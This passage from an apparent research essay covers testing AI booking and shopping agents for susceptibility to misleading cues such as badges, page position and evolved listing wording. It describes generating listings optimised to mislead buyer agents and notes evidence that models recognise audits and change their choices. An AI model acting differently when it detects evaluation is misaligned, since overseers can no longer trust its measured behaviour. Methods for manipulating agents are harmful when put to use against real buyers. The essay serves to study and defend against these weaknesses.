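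If the agent misses the parking charge more often after a run of cleaning fees, its recent finds have narrowed what it looks for. Some sequences should end with another cleaning fee, to show whether the run also made the agent better at finding cleaning fees.

A higher detection rate alone would not prove that it did. Suppose the agent flags 80% of the cleaning fees and 10% of the honest listings after a mixture, but 90% and 20% after a run. It finds more fees after the run because it flags both kinds of listing more often, but *d*′ is 2.12 in both cases, so it is no better at telling them apart.

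None of the experiments on language models described earlier made this comparison.

### A badge that is sometimes right

As with the shopping agents' preference for the top row, following a badge is unreasonable only if the agent could have learned that the badge was unreliable, so a fair test has to include feedback.

The agent makes a series of bookings and learns after each one which hotel was best. The testers vary how often the badge marks that hotel. With five hotels, a badge that marks the best one 20% of the time carries no information.

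The testers also measure how often the agent picks the best hotel when there are no badges. Suppose it does so 70% of the time. If its errors and the badge's are independent and spread evenly over the other hotels, the best policy when the badge and the agent's own judgement disagree is to follow whichever is right more often. The agent should therefore accept a badge that is right 90% of the time and overrule one that is right 50% of the time. It fails the test if, after dozens of bookings, it still follows the 50% badge or ignores the 90% badge.

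Yang and colleagues varied reliability during training instead. The two versions of the test can give different results, because an agent may learn from context that a badge is unreliable, then return to its old habit in the next session.

### Listings that evolve

The first five steps test only cues that someone has already thought of. The sixth step uses simulated evolution, which gives testers the best chance of finding others. They start with a varied population of hotel listings and select the ones that most often draw the agent away from a better hotel. They then make the next generation by copying those listings with random changes to the wording, layout and pictures. Price, location and other facts stay fixed, so a listing can't succeed by describing a better hotel.

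Bond and Kamil's control populations of moths have direct equivalents in listings. In one, listings breed at random, which shows what the changes do without selection. In the other, the testers use a formula based on the cue effects from the earlier steps to choose the parents. If the listings selected by the agent mislead it more than those selected by the formula, the agent has a weakness that the known effects don't explain. The testers can then compare the two populations to identify the cue responsible and add it to the list.

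The final comparison needs new trials, because selection favours lucky listings as well as effective ones. Suppose 100 listings each have a true success rate of 20%, and the testers try each one 20 times. More likely than not, at least one will succeed nine or more times, giving it an apparent success rate of at least 45%.

A second AI model can replace random mutation as the source of changes. Besbes and colleagues gave a model the sales figures for eight products and had it rewrite the description of one of them, with instructions not to invent features. They then repeated the same 200 trials with the products in the same positions. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The share did not change significantly in three quarters of cases, but one rewritten description for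 a phone cover raised it by 23.6 points.

This was a single round of changes. A full evolutionary test would repeat the process and include neutral rewrites, made without sales figures, to show whether the gains came from exploiting the buyer's preferences or from fresh wording. Some of the gains may be harmless, since a clearer description can help a buyer recognise a product's real advantages.

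### One result, several AI models

Gu and colleagues' experiment with renamed actions shows that testing a single AI model can be misleading. They tested three sizes of AgentLM, all trained on the same kind of records. When they replaced the action names with synonyms in one set of database tasks, the two smaller models did no worse, with scores going from 24 to 31.7 and from 38 to 38.3, but the largest model's score fell from 42 to 2. A developer who tested only the smaller models would have concluded that the names did not matter.

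Preferences can differ even between two versions of one product. Besbes and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top between its preview and its official release. Testers should also train or run each agent more than once where they can, because a difference between two models means little if two copies of the same model differ as much.

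### What existing benchmarks measure

Computer vision already has many tests that involve camouflage. *Deep Learning in Concealed Dense Prediction* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares 25 methods on 12 image datasets. The methods usually have to mark which pixels belong to a hidden object, and their score depends on how well the marked area matches the true one.

Such a score does not show which cue a program used, because it could be the same whether the program found a moth by its outline, its texture or a slight difference in colour. Zhao and colleagues come closer to identifying the cue by testing methods designed for one kind of concealment on another. But a failure on such a test has many possible explanations, because animals that match their background differ in many ways from glass objects or doctored photographs. Earlier experiments with paper moths and bark-patterned triangles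 suggest a more informative benchmark, in which the same object appears with markings that either cross its edge or stop short of it. A program that fails only when the markings cross the edge probably depends on the outline.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models answer consistently. Its 544 questions, which most people find easy, come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

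Some of the drop is inevitable under a stricter standard. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would give four right answers in a row only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also deliberately chose questions that were hard for AI models. They built each family around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

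A family of variants can reveal that a model is unreliable, but it doesn't isolate the cause. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout. If a model counts four mugs correctly in one picture but fails in another with different objects and a different arrangement, either change could be responsible. The exam also leaves out tool use and multi-step tasks, so it doesn't cover most of what an agent does.

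A narrower test is to reword a question without changing its content. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares ordinary accuracy with the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording tried. For the median model, these figures were 93.8% and 77.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and 70.6% and 46.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Of the GSM8K problems it first got wrong, the median model solved 64% in at least one other wording. The result on a single wording is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability or that it has a reliable one.

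These tests are still useful as a first check. A factorial experiment is worth running on families of questions with large differences between variants.

### Cues that come from the test itself

An artificial test case may contain unintended cues. An image editor can leave faint traces around an object it has moved, and a network might respond to those traces instead of the new background. The mock shop in Besbes and colleagues' experiment had no separate product pages, so its results may not apply to an agent that can open one and read the details.

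One safeguard is a placebo edit. If testers add a badge with an image editor, they should use the same editor to add something irrelevant of the same size to other listings. An effect that appears with both additions comes from the editing or the clutter.

An edit can also make a task harder for all models, which is why Gu and colleagues' comparison with untrained models matters. In TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, scores dropped substantially for both trained and untrained models, so that drop is weak evidence that training taught an agent to depend on names.

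Taylor and colleagues mixed dead insects with printed ones to check that the birds treated them alike. People testing an agent can likewise mix real listings with artificial ones and compare the size of each cue's effect in each set. If a badge matters only in the artificial listings, the test has measured a response to the artificial setting.

Recent AI models may also recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points out that Anthropic's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that such awareness had shaped a choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Random assignment partly protects against this, because the comparison is still fair within the test if the agent is equally suspicious of listings with and without a badge. But a suspicious agent might check every listing more carefully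 than it would for a real customer, and the testers would then underestimate the badge's effect in normal use. A badge that looks artificial would be worse, because the agent's suspicion would then differ between the two groups.

### Repairs that shift reliance to another cue

Suppose the test shows that the hotel agent relies too much on badges, and the developer retrains it on pages without them. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this can stop the agent responding to badges but make it depend more on position. For example, let the badge, the top position and the hotel's real quality have saliences of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and suppose that all three always agreed in the original training. The badge then ends with 60% of the total strength, position with 30% and quality with 10%. If the developer retrains the agent from scratch without badges, position's share rises to 75% and quality's to 25%.

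These figures apply to a linear learner with redundant cues, and a real agent may behave differently. Still, the example shows why retesting the badge alone is not enough. A cue that had little effect the first time can become important once a stronger one is removed, so the developer needs to repeat the whole factorial experiment.

Breaking the link between cues and quality is a better fix than removing one cue. The training pages could give badges and top positions to good and bad hotels alike, with enough varied examples that the agent can't memorise the exceptions.

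A shift from one cue to another can be an improvement. If any hotel can buy a badge but the website orders its results honestly, an agent that relies on position will serve travellers better than one that relies on badges. Testers can check this by measuring how much worse the agent's bookings are than the best available, before and after the repair, under manipulation that hotels could realistically attempt.

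They should also keep some cues and evolved listings secret from the developer. If the retrained agent resists every cue the developer knew about but still falls for the secret ones, it has learned to handle particular cues without learning to judge hotels by their quality.
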